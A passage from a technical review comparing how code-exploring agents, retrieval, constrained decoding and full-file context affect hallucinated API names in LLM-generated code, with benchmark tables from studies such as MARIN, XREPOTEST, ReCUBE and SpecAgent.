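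One result suggests that the search tool can matter for some tasks. With embeddings rather than keywords, the agent was more likely to edit at least one correct file when the task description had few distinctive words, and less likely when it had many. These effects roughly cancelled out in the overall figures.

Finding the file to edit is also a different problem from finding the definition of a function to call, where `grep` has an advantage that this experiment did not measure. If an agent searches the whole repository for `load_config` and gets no matches, that is good evidence that the project doesn't define it. An embedding search normally returns the closest passages even if none contains the name, so the agent would have to notice that the name was missing. But one of those passages might well contain `read_settings`, which `grep` would find only after the agent thought of another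 search term.

An earlier version of the experiment wrongly gave the ordinary shell a large lead because the copies of the repositories still contained the later fix in their version history. In 8 of 30 runs with the shell, the agent read a later commit that covered all the files it was supposed to find. Once Xue and colleagues removed the history, the shell's score on those 30 tasks fell from 33.3% to 13.3%, while the keyword index stayed at 16.7%. The same leak could distort a comparison with single-pass completion, because a model without tools can't look through the history. An agent that copied a correct name from the finished fix would seem to have avoided a hallucination by exploring the code.

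### Repairing a name after the code runs

Running the code can catch hallucinated names that reading and static checks miss. Calling `settings.load_config(path)` raises an `AttributeError` that includes the missing function's name, and recent versions of Python also suggest a similarly spelled name if there is one. Python won't suggest `read_settings` because it is too different from `load_config`, so the agent still has to search the module.

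This route needs a working environment and a test or script that reaches the faulty line. Agents often write such scripts themselves, and Krentsel and colleagues point out that a hallucination will pass a check that rests on the same false assumption as the code. For instance, an agent might test the server with Python's standard `Mock` object in place of the `settings` module, to avoid needing a real configuration file. By default, `Mock` accepts a call to any method, including `load_config`, so the test would pass but the server would still fail when it started.

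Scaffolds can make this kind of check compulsory too. In Claude Code, a user can set up a hook that runs a script, such as the project's tests, whenever the model is about to finish, and makes the model keep working if the script fails. If the hook blocks the model from stopping eight times in a row, Claude Code lets it stop anyway.

### How the routes combine

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much looking up names and running the code could each contribute. Suppose a model gets 40% of names wrong when it has not seen their definitions and 2% wrong when it has. The agent looks up 80% of the names it uses. Running the code then catches 90% of the remaining errors, and the agent repairs all of those.

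With neither reading nor running, the error rate is 40%. With reading alone, it is

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 40% = 1.6% + 8% = 9.6%.

Running the code leaves a tenth of that, or about 1%. If the agent ran its code but never looked anything up, a tenth of the original 40% would remain:

| Invented example | Code not run | Code run and errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| No names looked up | 40% | 4% |
| 80% of names looked up | 9.6% | 0.96% |

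In this example, reading removes about 30 percentage points of error if nobody runs the code, but only about 3 points if the agent runs it. The proportional reduction is 76% in both cases because the example assumes that running the code catches the same share of errors whether or not the agent has read anything. That assumption may not hold in practice, since the names an agent doesn't look up might also be the ones on lines that no test reaches.

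Most of the 9.6% comes from names the agent did not look up. Even if reading a definition prevented every error, the rate would fall only to 8%. Looking up 95% of names instead of 80% would bring it down to 3.9%. The result also depends on how well the agent repairs the errors it catches. If it repaired only half of them, about 5.3% of names would still be wrong at the end, instead of 1%.

A static check that caught half of the errors left after reading would reduce the rate from 9.6% to 4.8% before the code ran. But running the code would have caught some of those errors anyway, so the final rate would fall by less than half.

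Comparing final patches can't separate these contributions, because the correct line is the same however the agent arrived at it, as in the earlier example. Edits that a scaffold rejected don't appear in the final code. An agent that got 40% of its names wrong and repaired nearly all of them could produce the same patches as one that rarely made a mistake.

A researcher can check the trajectory to see whether `read_settings` appeared in a search result or an open file before the agent first wrote the call, and whether the agent had tried another name before that. If it had, the output just before the correction should show whether a static check or a failed run prompted it. To measure how many errors each route prevents, researchers would still need to disable one route at a time in controlled runs and count the invented names in both the first edit and the final patch. Yang and colleagues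 disabled SWE-agent's linter in this way, but they counted solved tasks rather than invented names.

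## Does supplying the right code without an agent already reduce hallucinated APIs?

A program can give a model the definitions it needs without having the model search for them. In experiments with older models, this removed most wrong API calls when the program found the right code, but the program often failed to find it. Results for newer models are mixed, and outdated or irrelevant code can itself cause errors.

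### Searching with the model's own wrong guess

A retriever usually searches with the programmer's request or the unfinished code, and neither may resemble the function the model needs. *De-Hallucinator* (Eghbali and Pradel, 2024) searches with the model's first answer instead. Eghbali and Pradel had noticed that a wrong completion is often similar to the right one, so a call to an invented function could help a program find the real one.

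The method starts with an index of the project. A program records each function's full name, parameters, any type annotations and documentation string, and similar details for classes and attributes. The model then completes the code as usual. The program uses embeddings to compare each line of the completion with the index, and adds the closest records to the top of the prompt as comments. The model then writes the code again from the expanded prompt. The new completion can serve as the next query, for up to three rounds.

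In Eghbali and Pradel's example, a function called `search` has to sort documents by how well they match a keyword, but the model sorts them by `x.score`, an attribute that doesn't exist. Using the unfinished function as the search query finds only `find_by_keyword`, which the code already calls. Using the model's faulty line instead finds `relevance(document, keyword)`, and the next completion calls it. But the completion they mark as correct passes the two arguments in the opposite order, so a real name doesn't guarantee a correct call. Searching with the model's invented line might also have worked in the earlier `load_config` example, because `settings.load_config(path)` shares two words with `read_settings(path)`.

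Eghbali and Pradel tested the loop on 440 Python completion tasks with four models, the largest of which had 15.5 billion parameters. They counted calls that matched the original code exactly, including the arguments, so the results don't show whether the code passed tests or how often the models invented names. The share of exact matches rose from 8.3% to 13.4% for the model that gained most and from 4.8% to 5.9% for the smallest. Ordinary retrieval reached 11.6% and 4.8% for the same two models. These figures are low partly because the researchers had removed calls that the models already got right. They also scored the best of several completions from the loop, so some of the gain may come from extra attempts.

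The retriever was the main obstacle. In a sample of 20 tasks per model, the original code used 22 to 25 APIs, and after three rounds the prompt contained the right definition for only three to six of them. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well a model uses the right definition when the prompt contains it.

A second experiment came closer to counting hallucinated names. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote tests for 12 JavaScript projects, and Eghbali and Pradel looked for crashes with the two error messages that usually mean a missing function or property. About 16% of the tests from an existing tool, TestPilot, crashed this way. TestPilot could already show the model the error message and ask it to try again, which made an average of 19.3 crashing tests pass. Adding the retrieved definitions raised this to 31.4. Both methods had access to error messages, so the difference suggests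 that definitions help even when the model has execution feedback. Still, only 26.8% of the 622 prompts with retrieved definitions produced a test without such an error.

### Restricting the model to names that exist

Another approach prevents the model from finishing an invalid name. *Teaching Code LLMs to Use Autocompletion Tools in Repository-Level Code Generation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) connects a model to Jedi, a program that lists possible completions as a programmer types. In the paper's example, CodeLlama writes `self._updates`, but the class calls this attribute `_registered_updates`. Jedi can list 68 valid attributes at that point, in alphabetical order, and the right one is 46th. Jedi can't determine which of these the code needs, but the model can help choose.

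The system, called ToolGen, needs some extra training. Wang and colleagues took 249,298 Python functions and inserted a marker before each name that Jedi could have suggested. They then trained models on these functions to produce the marker themselves. When a model generates the marker, the program gets the valid names from Jedi and restricts the model's choice to those names.

Wang and colleagues used a static check to measure how many generated functions were free of undefined variables and missing attributes. Across three models and 12,406 functions, ToolGen raised that share by 44.9% to 57.7%. These appear to be relative gains, so they don't show how many functions still contained an invalid name. On a separate set of 176 tasks with tests, the pass rate rose by 40% for CodeT5 and 25% for CodeLlama but did not change for CodeGPT, even though CodeGPT had produced fewer invalid names in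 the static check.

MARIN (Chen et al., 2025) applies a similar restriction without retraining the model. It chooses context by following the current file's import statements, rather than by looking for similar text as De-Hallucinator does. For each imported file, it adds an outline to the prompt with the classes, fields and function signatures but not the function bodies. It also adds the functions that the unfinished code calls and a list of the methods that are valid at that point.

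The program then arranges the valid names in a tree, with one token at each step. `willReact`, for instance, is the path `will`, `Re`, `act`. If *n* is the point that the model has reached in the tree and *s*(*v*) is the model's score for token *v*, the next token is

argmax *s*(*v*), over the tokens *v* that follow *n* in the tree.

Without help, the model in Chen and colleagues' example wrote `isReacting()`. The tree has no path for that name, so the constraint rules it out. A similar rule stops the model from passing arguments to a method that takes none, or omitting them from one that needs them.

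Chen and colleagues compared the methods on their benchmark of 416 Java calls. The table shows the average error rate across six models, separately for calls in the first and second half of a function. The row for MARIN's context alone is calculated by taking MARIN's error rate and adding back the reduction they attribute to the constraint.

| What the model received | Wrong calls, first half, % | Wrong calls, second half, % |
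|---|---|---|
| The unfinished function | 69.7 | 66.7 |
| De-Hallucinator, one round | 62.1 | 63.0 |
| Similar snippets from the project | 55.9 | 54.5 |
| MARIN's context, no constraint | 28.8 | 24.2 |
| MARIN's context and constraint | 17.3 | 12.0 |

About 78% of MARIN's improvement therefore came from the context. The outlines of imported files mattered most. Removing them nearly tripled the error rate for calls in the first half, while removing the called functions and the list of valid methods raised it by 82%. A list of names seems less useful than the class definitions around them, which fits the earlier finding that 44% of calls in the Huawei project were still wrong with such a list.

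The ablation also suggests that the benchmark counts real API names as hallucinations when they differ from the original call. When the model saw only the unfinished function, the constraint reduced the error rate for calls in the first half by 16.1 points, but it stayed above 50%. If the constraint worked as described, nearly all the remaining errors must have been real names. So the fall from 69.7% to 17.3% includes many cases in which the model picked a better real method, and the reduction in invented names alone is unknown.

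Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on 109 samples from Huawei's internal Java projects, using two of the company's own models. For the smaller model, the error rate was 85.5% without help, 60.9% with similar snippets and 25.5% with MARIN. De-Hallucinator made almost no difference, with an error rate of 86.2%. Its first step depends on the model making a guess that resembles the right answer, and the model is probably less likely to do that in code with unfamiliar conventions.

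These results show that following import statements can supply much of what an exploring agent would find by searching. In the running example, `server.py` imports the `settings` module, so MARIN's approach would put `read_settings(path)` in the prompt without any search. But the test was easy in some respects, because the model had to fill in a single call at a marked position, in code that already imported what it needed. In a larger task, the model may have to decide which file to use, and the import statement may not exist yet. The constraint also requires control over the model's token scores at every step, which commercial services generally don't offer.

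### What the surrounding file does for more recent models

*XREPOTEST* (Le Quang, Cao Van et al., 2026) tested more recent models on a less controlled task. The benchmark asks a model to write unit tests for 3,642 functions from real repositories in Rust, Go, Julia, PHP and Ruby. The standard prompt contains the function and the signature of its class. Another condition adds the rest of the file. In both conditions, the model answers in one pass.

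Le Quang and colleagues ran the generated tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B and assigned each failure to a category, so they measured invented names as well as passed tests. Their "API hallucination" category covers nonexistent libraries, functions and fields, calls with the wrong arguments, and a few deprecated names.

The results for Go show why shares within this category can mislead. When the models saw the whole file, nonexistent libraries fell from 23.2% of hallucinations to 3.9%, and nonexistent functions or fields rose from 71.2% to 85.9%. Le Quang and colleagues conclude that context fixed the imports but led models to overgeneralize and invent plausible methods. However, the total rate of hallucinations also fell. Multiplying the shares by the totals gives the percentage of all generated tests that failed for each reason:

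| Language | All API hallucinations, % (function only → whole file) | Nonexistent libraries, % | Nonexistent functions or fields, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | 48.1 → 36.1 | 37.4 → 26.3 | 8.1 → 6.9 |
| Go | 18.9 → 14.4 | 4.4 → 0.6 | 13.4 → 12.3 |
| Julia | 47.9 → 50.1 | 15.7 → 19.4 | 16.5 → 19.6 |
| Ruby | 42.2 → 41.9 | 32.4 → 32.5 | 8.1 → 7.7 |
| PHP | 35.6 → 40.6 | 31.6 → 37.5 | 3.6 → 2.7 |

In Go, then, nonexistent functions and fields became slightly less common overall. They make up a larger share only because nonexistent libraries almost disappeared. This makes sense because a Go file lists its imports at the top, where the model can copy them, but doesn't necessarily define the types that the function uses. A wrong guess about those types can be very close. In one Go test from the standard condition, GPT-5.2 used the field `res.Occurrences`, but the real field is lowercase `occurrences`.

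The high figures for nonexistent libraries in other languages probably overstate how many packages were made up. Le Quang and colleagues sorted failures by error message without checking names against a registry, so their count probably includes wrong paths to real code, such as a Rust import that names the wrong module.

Part of the apparent rise in Julia comes from how failures were classified. Each test gets only one category, and a Julia test that doesn't parse counts as a syntax error even if it also contains invented names. With the whole file in the prompt, syntax errors and similar failures fell from 15.6% to 8.7%, so more tests ran far enough to reveal a missing name. Among the tests without such failures, the hallucination rate fell slightly, from 56.7% to 54.9%. Excluding these failures also shrinks the increase in PHP, but the rate still rises from 43.0% to 46.2%.

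The effect also varied widely between models. In Ruby, the extra context lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's hallucination rate from 49.8% to 32.7% but raised GPT-5.2's from 23.4% to 38.8%. The Ruby rates are hard to compare, though, because all three models were much less likely to call the function they were supposed to test when the prompt included the whole file. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of tests that called it directly fell from 85.6% to 53.2%. Tests that don't call the function may also leave out the names that are hard to get right.

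Le Quang and colleagues also tried more targeted context. They used a language server to look up the function's argument types and the signatures of the functions it calls, which a careful agent might look up itself. For this condition they reported the tests' pass rate, the share of the function's lines that the tests ran, and how often the tests called the function directly, but not invented names. In Rust, Claude Sonnet 4.5's pass rate rose from 12.8% to 13.5% with these definitions and to 21.2% with the whole file. GPT-5.2's pass rate fell from 12.2% to 11.5% with the definitions and rose to 17.9% with the file. In Julia, the definitions lowered the pass rate for both models. The rest of the file apparently had useful information that the definitions lacked, such as import statements and examples of how the code calls its own functions.

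This benchmark is weaker evidence than MARIN's results that context alone solves the problem. Even with the whole file, over a third of the tests in every language except Go failed because of errors that Le Quang and colleagues classed as API hallucinations. But the file often didn't contain the relevant definitions, so the models were still guessing some names. Le Quang and colleagues also ran an agent on a subset of the functions but did not report how often it hallucinated APIs.

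### What happens when the supplied code is out of date

A retriever can also return an outdated version of the right function, because many systems search a prebuilt index and the code may have changed since it was indexed. In *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models ignore an outdated definition or copy it.

Weng and colleagues searched the history of five Python projects (click, flask, httpx, requests and rich) for changes to a function's parameters and kept 17 examples. For each one, they took the function's signature from just before and just after the change. The model had to write a short piece of code that called the function. Its prompt contained the current signature, the outdated one, both, or neither, and never indicated which version was current. They then compared the call with patterns for the two versions, but did not run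 any tests.

| Signature in the prompt | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B: outdated calls | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B: current calls | GPT-4.1 mini: outdated calls | GPT-4.1 mini: current calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0 of 17 | 17 of 17 | 0 of 17 | 15 of 17 |
| Outdated | 15 of 17 | 0 of 17 | 13 of 17 | 1 of 17 |
| Neither | 0 of 17 | 1 of 17 | 0 of 17 | 1 of 17 |

Both models usually followed whichever signature they received. Without one, they almost never produced the right call and never produced the outdated one. The only success without a signature was `Session.get` from requests, a popular function that the models had probably seen in training. With both signatures in the prompt, Qwen made the outdated call in 4 of 17 cases and GPT-4.1 mini in 5, regardless of which version came first. Adding the current signature prevented most of the errors even with the old one still in the prompt.

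Of the 28 outdated calls, 22 left out an argument that the new version requires. These are not hallucinated APIs in the strict sense, because every name in the call is real, although the call would normally fail with the same `TypeError` as one with an invented parameter. Another five passed an argument that the function no longer accepts, which does count as a hallucinated API. In the last case, the model wrote its own copy of the old function.

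The experiment shows that copying can happen but not how common it is in practice. With only 17 examples, the 95% confidence interval for Qwen's rate of outdated calls runs from 66% to 97%. Qwen scored perfectly with the current signature partly because Weng and colleagues had dropped two examples that it failed in an earlier check. When they ran Qwen on all 19, it got 18 right with the current signature and made the outdated call in 15 with the old one. They also instructed the models to rely on the retrieved code. In earlier trials, strong models often ignored misleading snippets if the task named the intended API.

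When an exploring agent opens a file in the repository, it gets the version that the new code will run with. This advantage has little to do with how well the agent searches, and the agent can lose it by using a stale index or relying on a definition it read before changing the file. A retrieval system without an agent can also supply up-to-date context if it rebuilds its index after every change.

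### When to leave documentation out

Even current documentation can increase errors if it describes the wrong function. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (2024) introduced CloudAPIBench, which measures hallucinated APIs in code for the cloud services AWS and Azure and groups the APIs by how often they occur. Adding documentation to the prompt significantly improved results for rare APIs but could increase errors for common ones, because the retriever sometimes returned irrelevant pages.

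A simple calculation shows how both results can come from the same retriever. Suppose that it finds the right page with probability *r*. Let *g* be the model's error rate with the right page and *w* its error rate with a wrong one. If the program always retrieves, the overall error rate is

*rg* + (1 − *r*)*w*.

With invented values of *r* = 0.7, *g* = 5% and *w* = 30%, the error rate with retrieval is 3.5% + 9% = 12.5%. Retrieval would cut errors sharply for a rare API that the model gets wrong 60% of the time without documentation, but would add 4.5 percentage points of error for a common API that it gets wrong only 8% of the time. A better retriever would lower the error rate above which documentation helps, but as long as *w* is high, documentation will still increase errors for some APIs.

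*On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* therefore proposes retrieving documentation only when the model seems to need it. One test looks the API up in an index. The other triggers retrieval when the model's confidence in the call falls below a threshold. Combining the two gave the best results on CloudAPIBench across the models tested.

A confidence threshold works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong, and the earlier evidence on phantom packages gives some reason to doubt that it is. An index lookup would catch a nonexistent name regardless of the model's confidence, but only if the index matches the installed version.

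## With the model held fixed, does an exploring agent beat one pass?

No published study appears to have counted hallucinated APIs in one model's code on the same tasks with and without exploration. Researchers who ran the same model both ways counted passed tests or correctly identified files. By those measures, early exploring agents easily beat retrieval. But in a 2026 comparison, three newer models did about as well in one pass as when exploring, when all the relevant files fitted in the prompt.

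### The closest count of invented names

Kitsios, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *No More Import Errors*, had models write unit tests for Python and Java projects and counted the tests that failed because of an invalid import. These errors include importing a real class from the wrong package, which counts as hallucinating an API because nothing exists at the path the model wrote. GPT-5.2 made such an error in 18 of 103 Java tasks, even though its prompt contained the bug report and the patch that fixed the bug.

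They then compared several ways of removing the errors. Retrieval left 45% of them unresolved. Agentic repair, in which the model revises a test after seeing the result of running it, left 43%. A static method for resolving missing dependencies, taken from an earlier tool, LIBRO, left 10%. Kitsios and colleagues' own method left none, because it restricts the model to valid imports as it writes, much as MARIN does for method names.

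The 43% figure is for repair after an error, so it doesn't show how many invalid imports the model would have written if it had read the code first. Kitsios and colleagues also cite an analysis of eight coding agents in which import errors were the most common kind (1,515 cases, or 23% of all errors). All eight agents left import errors in their final submissions. But this analysis, as they describe it, had no single-pass condition, so the agents may still have made fewer import errors than the same models would have without tools.

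### What a pass rate can show about invented names

The import study also gives a rough idea of how much passing tests depends on valid names. When Kitsios and colleagues eliminated every import error, only about 14% of the affected tests became correct, presumably because most of the rest had other faults. The overall share of correct tests rose by one to four percentage points.

Suppose that a share *h* of a model's answers contain an invented name, that exploration prevents a share *f* of these errors, and that a share *r* of the corrected answers then pass. The pass rate rises by

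*f* × *h* × *r*.

If *h* is GPT-5.2's import error rate of 17.5% and *r* is 14%, an agent that prevented every error (*f* = 1) would gain about 2.5 points. This is only an illustration, because the 14% is an average from other experiments in the study. A benchmark of a few hundred tasks could easily miss a gain that small, since with 366 tasks and a pass rate near 30%, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 3.4 points.

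An agent could therefore invent far fewer names than single-pass completion and still have nearly the same pass rate. A large gain in passed tests probably comes mostly from something else, such as finding the right file or understanding the bug better, unless invented names were very common to begin with.

### Early agents against retrieval

The first large gains came from SWE-agent. The resolve rates given earlier for SWE-agent and the best retrieval system came from different models, but Yang and colleagues also reported each model under both methods:

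| Model | Retrieval and one pass, % resolved | SWE-agent, % resolved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.3 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.8 | 10.5 |

In the retrieval system, a keyword search chose the files and the model wrote its patch in one pass. If the search missed the file with the bug, the model had almost no chance of fixing it. The model also had to write its change in the strict format of a patch file, which models often got wrong, while SWE-agent edited files directly.

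SWE-agent also had a linter and execution feedback. The linter can't account for most of the gain, because GPT-4 Turbo with only a plain shell resolved 11.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, compared with 2.7% for retrieval. But the agent with the shell could still run code and try again. The agent did much better than one pass with poorly chosen files, but there is little evidence here about whether it invented fewer names.

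CodeAgent (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing the lookup itself. One of its five tools could list the symbols defined in a file or return the code for a named class or function. Compared with the same models without tools, the agent raised the share of tasks with passing tests by 18.1% to 250% in relative terms. With GPT-3.5, it used the symbol tool about 2.5 times per task, more than any other tool, and removing that tool lowered the pass rate markedly. Since the agent kept its other tools, that drop is better evidence that looking up definitions helps than the overall gain is. But the drop is still in passed tests rather than a measure of hallucinated APIs, and a definition can help a model in ways other than giving it the right name, such as by showing what a function returns.

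### ReCUBE: the same files in the prompt or on disk

A fairer test gives the single-pass model everything the agent could find. In ReCUBE, Hong and colleagues did this for 366 Python files from 20 popular repositories, all created after the latest training cutoff of the models they tested. They replaced the function bodies in each file with placeholders and had models rebuild the file. They left the function signatures and any documentation in place, but more than half the files had no documentation.

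The benchmark also removes the import statements, so the model has to work out which classes and functions the file needs and where they are defined. That makes the benchmark more relevant to hallucinated APIs than most. A wrong import at the top of a file normally stops Python from loading it, so every test fails, whereas an invented method inside one function affects only the tests that reach it.

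The full-context prompt also included each library's PyPI description. The agent had the libraries installed, ran in mini-SWE-agent and could take up to 75 steps. Claude Opus 4.1 generated the 10,785 tests, and Hong and colleagues checked that they passed on the original files. The researchers did not count invented names.

Each cell in the table below gives the percentage of files that passed every test, then the average percentage of tests passed per file. The last column gives the results for an agent with extra tools for finding code that calls the target file.

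| Model (context window in tokens) | Full-context prompting | Plain agent | Agent with caller tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small (131,000) | 21.76 / 30.20 | 23.82 / 35.21 | 25.76 / 38.45 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B (256,000) | 25.34 / 38.54 | 25.76 / 38.94 | 28.45 / 43.36 |
| GPT-5 Mini (400,000) | 33.43 / 54.02 | 31.22 / 50.56 | 38.78 / 58.39 |

Five more models appear in the main results only with full-context prompting. The share of files that passed every test ranged from 18.66% for Claude 3 Haiku to 37.57% for GPT-5.

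Hong and colleagues conclude that plain exploration helps most when a model's context window is small, and that the advantage shrinks and can reverse as the window grows. The table fits that pattern, but three models are very few to establish it, and they differ in much besides their context windows. The differences are also small. Out of 366 files, Devstral gains about eight, GPT-5 Mini loses about eight, and Qwen gains one or two. None of these differences reaches one standard error if we treat the runs as independent samples. The average share of tests passed changes more, rising 5.0 points for Devstral and falling 3.5 for GPT-5 Mini.

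Some of Devstral's gain could come from the output limit. In the full-context condition, the two open models had to return the whole file in a single answer of at most 8,192 tokens, while an agent could write it in several steps.

The safest conclusion is that the plain agent did about as well as a single pass with all the files. That is a fairly good result for exploration, since the agent had to find the relevant files itself. But there is no sign that choosing its own files helped the agent write better code than it would have with all of them provided. GPT-5 Mini did slightly worse with the agent than in one pass, even though the agent could also run its code. The agent also cost about 12 cents per file with that model, compared with 3 cents for one pass.

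### When the files no longer fit

Exploration has a clearer advantage when the prompt is too long for the model. Hong and colleagues combined groups of files from the same repository to make a larger version of the benchmark, with 138 of the same target files. The prompts averaged 146,000 tokens and reached 338,000. About 39% of them exceeded Devstral's limit, and those attempts failed.

| Model | Full-context prompting, average % of tests passed | Plain agent, average % of tests passed |
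|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small | 13.72 | 33.74 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 38.36 | 35.48 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 55.86 | 54.47 |

Devstral's 20-point gain shows that an agent can work on a repository too large for its model's context window. Qwen did slightly worse with the agent, even though the longest prompts exceeded its window too. So these results don't suggest that exploration generally works better as repositories grow, at least until much of the code no longer fits in the window.

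### What went wrong in the failed files

Hong and colleagues don't break down the failed tests in ReCUBE by exception, so their results don't show how many of the failures came from invented names. A static check of the submitted files would give part of the answer, because both methods produced a complete version of the same file.

The paper leaves GPT-OSS 20B's agent results out of its main comparison because the model made about 25 formatting errors per task when it tried to issue commands to the agent's scaffold. These errors had nothing to do with knowledge of the code, but a model that struggles with the scaffold can do worse as an agent even if reading the files would have helped it.

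In another condition, the single-pass model first listed the libraries, classes and functions that the file would use, then wrote the file. This raised the share of files passing every test by 0.55 points for GPT-5 Mini and lowered it by 0.48 for Qwen and 2.54 for Devstral. Listing therefore made little difference for the two larger models and may have hurt Devstral, the smallest, possibly because the extra text took up space in its context window.

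Some of the tests are also too weak to detect a bad call. One test file that Hong and colleagues show as an example has two tests that only assert `True` and 20 that do nothing. Code with an invented method would pass all of them as long as it loaded.

### Why the caller tools helped

The largest gain in ReCUBE came from changing the agent's tools. GPT-5 Mini's file completion rate was 7.56 percentage points higher with the caller tools than with a plain shell, and 5.35 points higher than in a single pass. With those tools, it slightly exceeded the larger GPT-5's single-pass result on this measure, but not on the average share of tests passed.

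The tools use a graph of the repository's files, classes and functions. Before the agent starts reading, one command lists parent classes, other files that call the target file's functions, neighbouring files with the imports they share, and files with a similar structure. The agent can also query the graph with short scripts. Another tool checks the finished file for syntax errors and unfinished functions, and the agent's instructions made this check mandatory.

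Hong and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to finding callers. But callers mostly show how other code uses the target file, while a hallucinated API usually concerns code that the target file uses. In the running example, a file that starts the server would show how to call `server.py` but probably wouldn't mention `settings.read_settings`. The list of shared imports seems more likely to prevent invented names, because a neighbouring file may already import the right function. Hong and colleagues didn't test the parts of the toolkit separately, so the gain could also come partly from the syntax check.

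Opening callers may matter for some difficult tasks, but the evidence for a general effect is weak. Among the plain agent's runs, the share of calling files that the agent opened had almost no correlation with the share of tests it passed (0.01 for GPT-5 Mini and −0.11 for Qwen). When the tasks are split into four levels of difficulty, both models had a correlation of about 0.4 in the second-hardest group. The other six correlations were not significant, and three of them, all in the easier groups, were negative.

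Tools that show a repository's structure have also helped another agent. *DPIAgent* (2026) describes an agent that writes tests to reproduce reported bugs. Letting it navigate a graph of the repository improved its results and cut its steps by 29%. The experiment compared two versions of the agent on test generation, so it doesn't show how either would compare with one pass.

### Exploring before the programmer starts

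ReCUBE's callers may also reveal more than a programmer would normally know. They call functions in the target file because that file once existed in full, whereas someone writing a new function would usually have no callers to read. Ma, Koul and colleagues (2025) call this problem "future context leakage" in *SpecAgent*. To avoid it in their benchmark, they had a separate agent remove the target function from each repository, along with its callers, related imports and other traces.

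Their system also separates exploring from writing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet explores the repository in advance and stores 12 blocks of useful context for each file. When a programmer starts a function in that file, a smaller Qwen3 model completes it in one pass with the stored context. The smaller model can't run code or try again, so execution feedback and repeated attempts can't explain any improvement.

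Ma and colleagues tested this on 980 functions from 11 open-source projects and measured how often the first attempt passed the tests. They did not count invented names.

| Context from other files | Qwen3 8B, % passed | Qwen3 30B, % passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.22 | 18.37 |
| Keyword search | 17.55 | 18.88 |
| Outlines of imported files | 16.73 | 17.45 |
| Code found by the agent | 20.92 | 23.27 |
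| The agent's predictions of future functions | 22.35 | 23.67 |
| Code and predictions combined | 27.86 | 27.96 |
| Code chosen by an agent that could see the answer | 40.20 | 40.10 |

The fourth row is the most relevant. Code found by the agent raised the pass rate by nearly five points over no outside context, and by three to four points over a keyword search. Ma and colleagues ran the keyword search on the original repositories, so it even had the advantage of the leaked callers. Exploration seems to have found more useful code than the keyword search did, though a much stronger model did the exploring. The experiment doesn't show whether Qwen would have gained as much from its own searches.

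Most of the further improvement came from predicting what the programmer would write. Replacing one of the 12 retrieved blocks with a function predicted by Claude raised the 8B Qwen model's pass rate from 20.92% to 27.76%, but Qwen may have copied Claude's draft. The full system's gain of 9 to 11 points over the best retrieval methods is therefore a poor estimate of how much reading the codebase helps.

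The outlines of imported files barely helped, although similar outlines had greatly reduced wrong calls in the MARIN experiments. Much of the difference may come from what each experiment measured. In the MARIN experiments, the model only had to fill in one call, so getting the name right was enough. Here it had to write an entire function, and knowing which names exist doesn't help much if the logic is wrong.

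Ma and colleagues also measured how much leaked callers can help. When their agent explored the repositories with the callers still in place, the pass rate rose by another 3.1 points for the smaller model and 6.3 for the larger. ReCUBE's caller tools probably benefited similarly. Someone repairing an existing file would get this benefit because the callers already exist, but someone adding a new function would not.

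Even when the exploring agent could see the correct function while choosing context, the completions failed about 60% of the time, so better context can prevent only some of these models' failures. Stored context may also include outdated definitions, as described earlier.

### What searching adds to one retrieval call

ReCUBE and SpecAgent don't show which part of an agent's search is useful. An agent can write a better query than a retriever that searches with the programmer's whole request, and it can also open the results and reject the irrelevant ones. *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (Lasbordes, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) separated these two effects for the task of finding which files a bug fix should change.

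One experiment used a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained to use colgrep, a tool that searches code by meaning. In one condition, the agent had to answer after its first batch of searches. In another, it could continue for up to ten turns. The comparison also included a single retrieval call that used the full bug report as the query.

The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of returned files that were correct with the share of correct files that were returned. No condition involved writing code, so the study did not measure passed tests or hallucinated names.

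| Method | Python tasks, F1 in % | Tasks in seven other languages, F1 in % | Average searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One keyword search | 53.67 | 34.77 | 1.00 |
| One search with colgrep | 59.67 | 46.79 | 1.00 |
| Agent, one turn | 61.86 | 51.25 | 2.00 |
| Agent, several turns | 67.34 | 53.37 | 2.06 |

The single searches had a large advantage because Lasbordes and colleagues used the known answers to pick the right files from the top ten results. A real retriever would have to choose without those answers. The agent still did better after one turn, usually by replacing the long bug report with two shorter, more specific queries.

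Allowing more turns added 5.5 points for Python and 2.1 for the other languages. The agent ran almost no extra searches and mainly used the additional turns to open files and check the results. Reading therefore seems to have helped beyond improving the queries, although part of the difference may come from training the agent for several turns and then cutting it off after one.

Checking results in this way could also help with API names, because the agent would see the definition before using it. But after the full training, agents with colgrep scored higher on the Python tasks than agents with only `grep` and other shell commands at finding the right files (67.29% against 63.75%), and much lower at identifying the functions to change (9.53% against 25.05%). Lasbordes and colleagues suggest that exact text matching may help distinguish symbols within a file. This supports the earlier argument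 that `grep` has an advantage when an agent needs an exact name, though these agents were looking for functions to edit, not functions to call.

### A fixed pipeline against a free agent

A program can also set the order in which a model searches the code, reads it and tests its own work. Agentless, for example, finds the likely location of a bug, writes a patch and then validates it. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared recorded runs of Agentless and SWE-agent on 289 SWE-bench tasks.

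| Outcome | Tasks | Average steps, SWE-agent | Average steps, Agentless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both solved it | 54 | 20.4 | 13.0 |
| Only SWE-agent solved it | 15 | 30.7 | 13.0 |
| Only Agentless solved it | 63 | 33.3 | 13.0 |
| Neither solved it | 157 | 36.8 | 13.0 |

Agentless solved 117 of the tasks (40%) and SWE-agent solved 69 (24%), although SWE-agent took about 33 steps on average and Agentless always took 13. The difference in tasks solved is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

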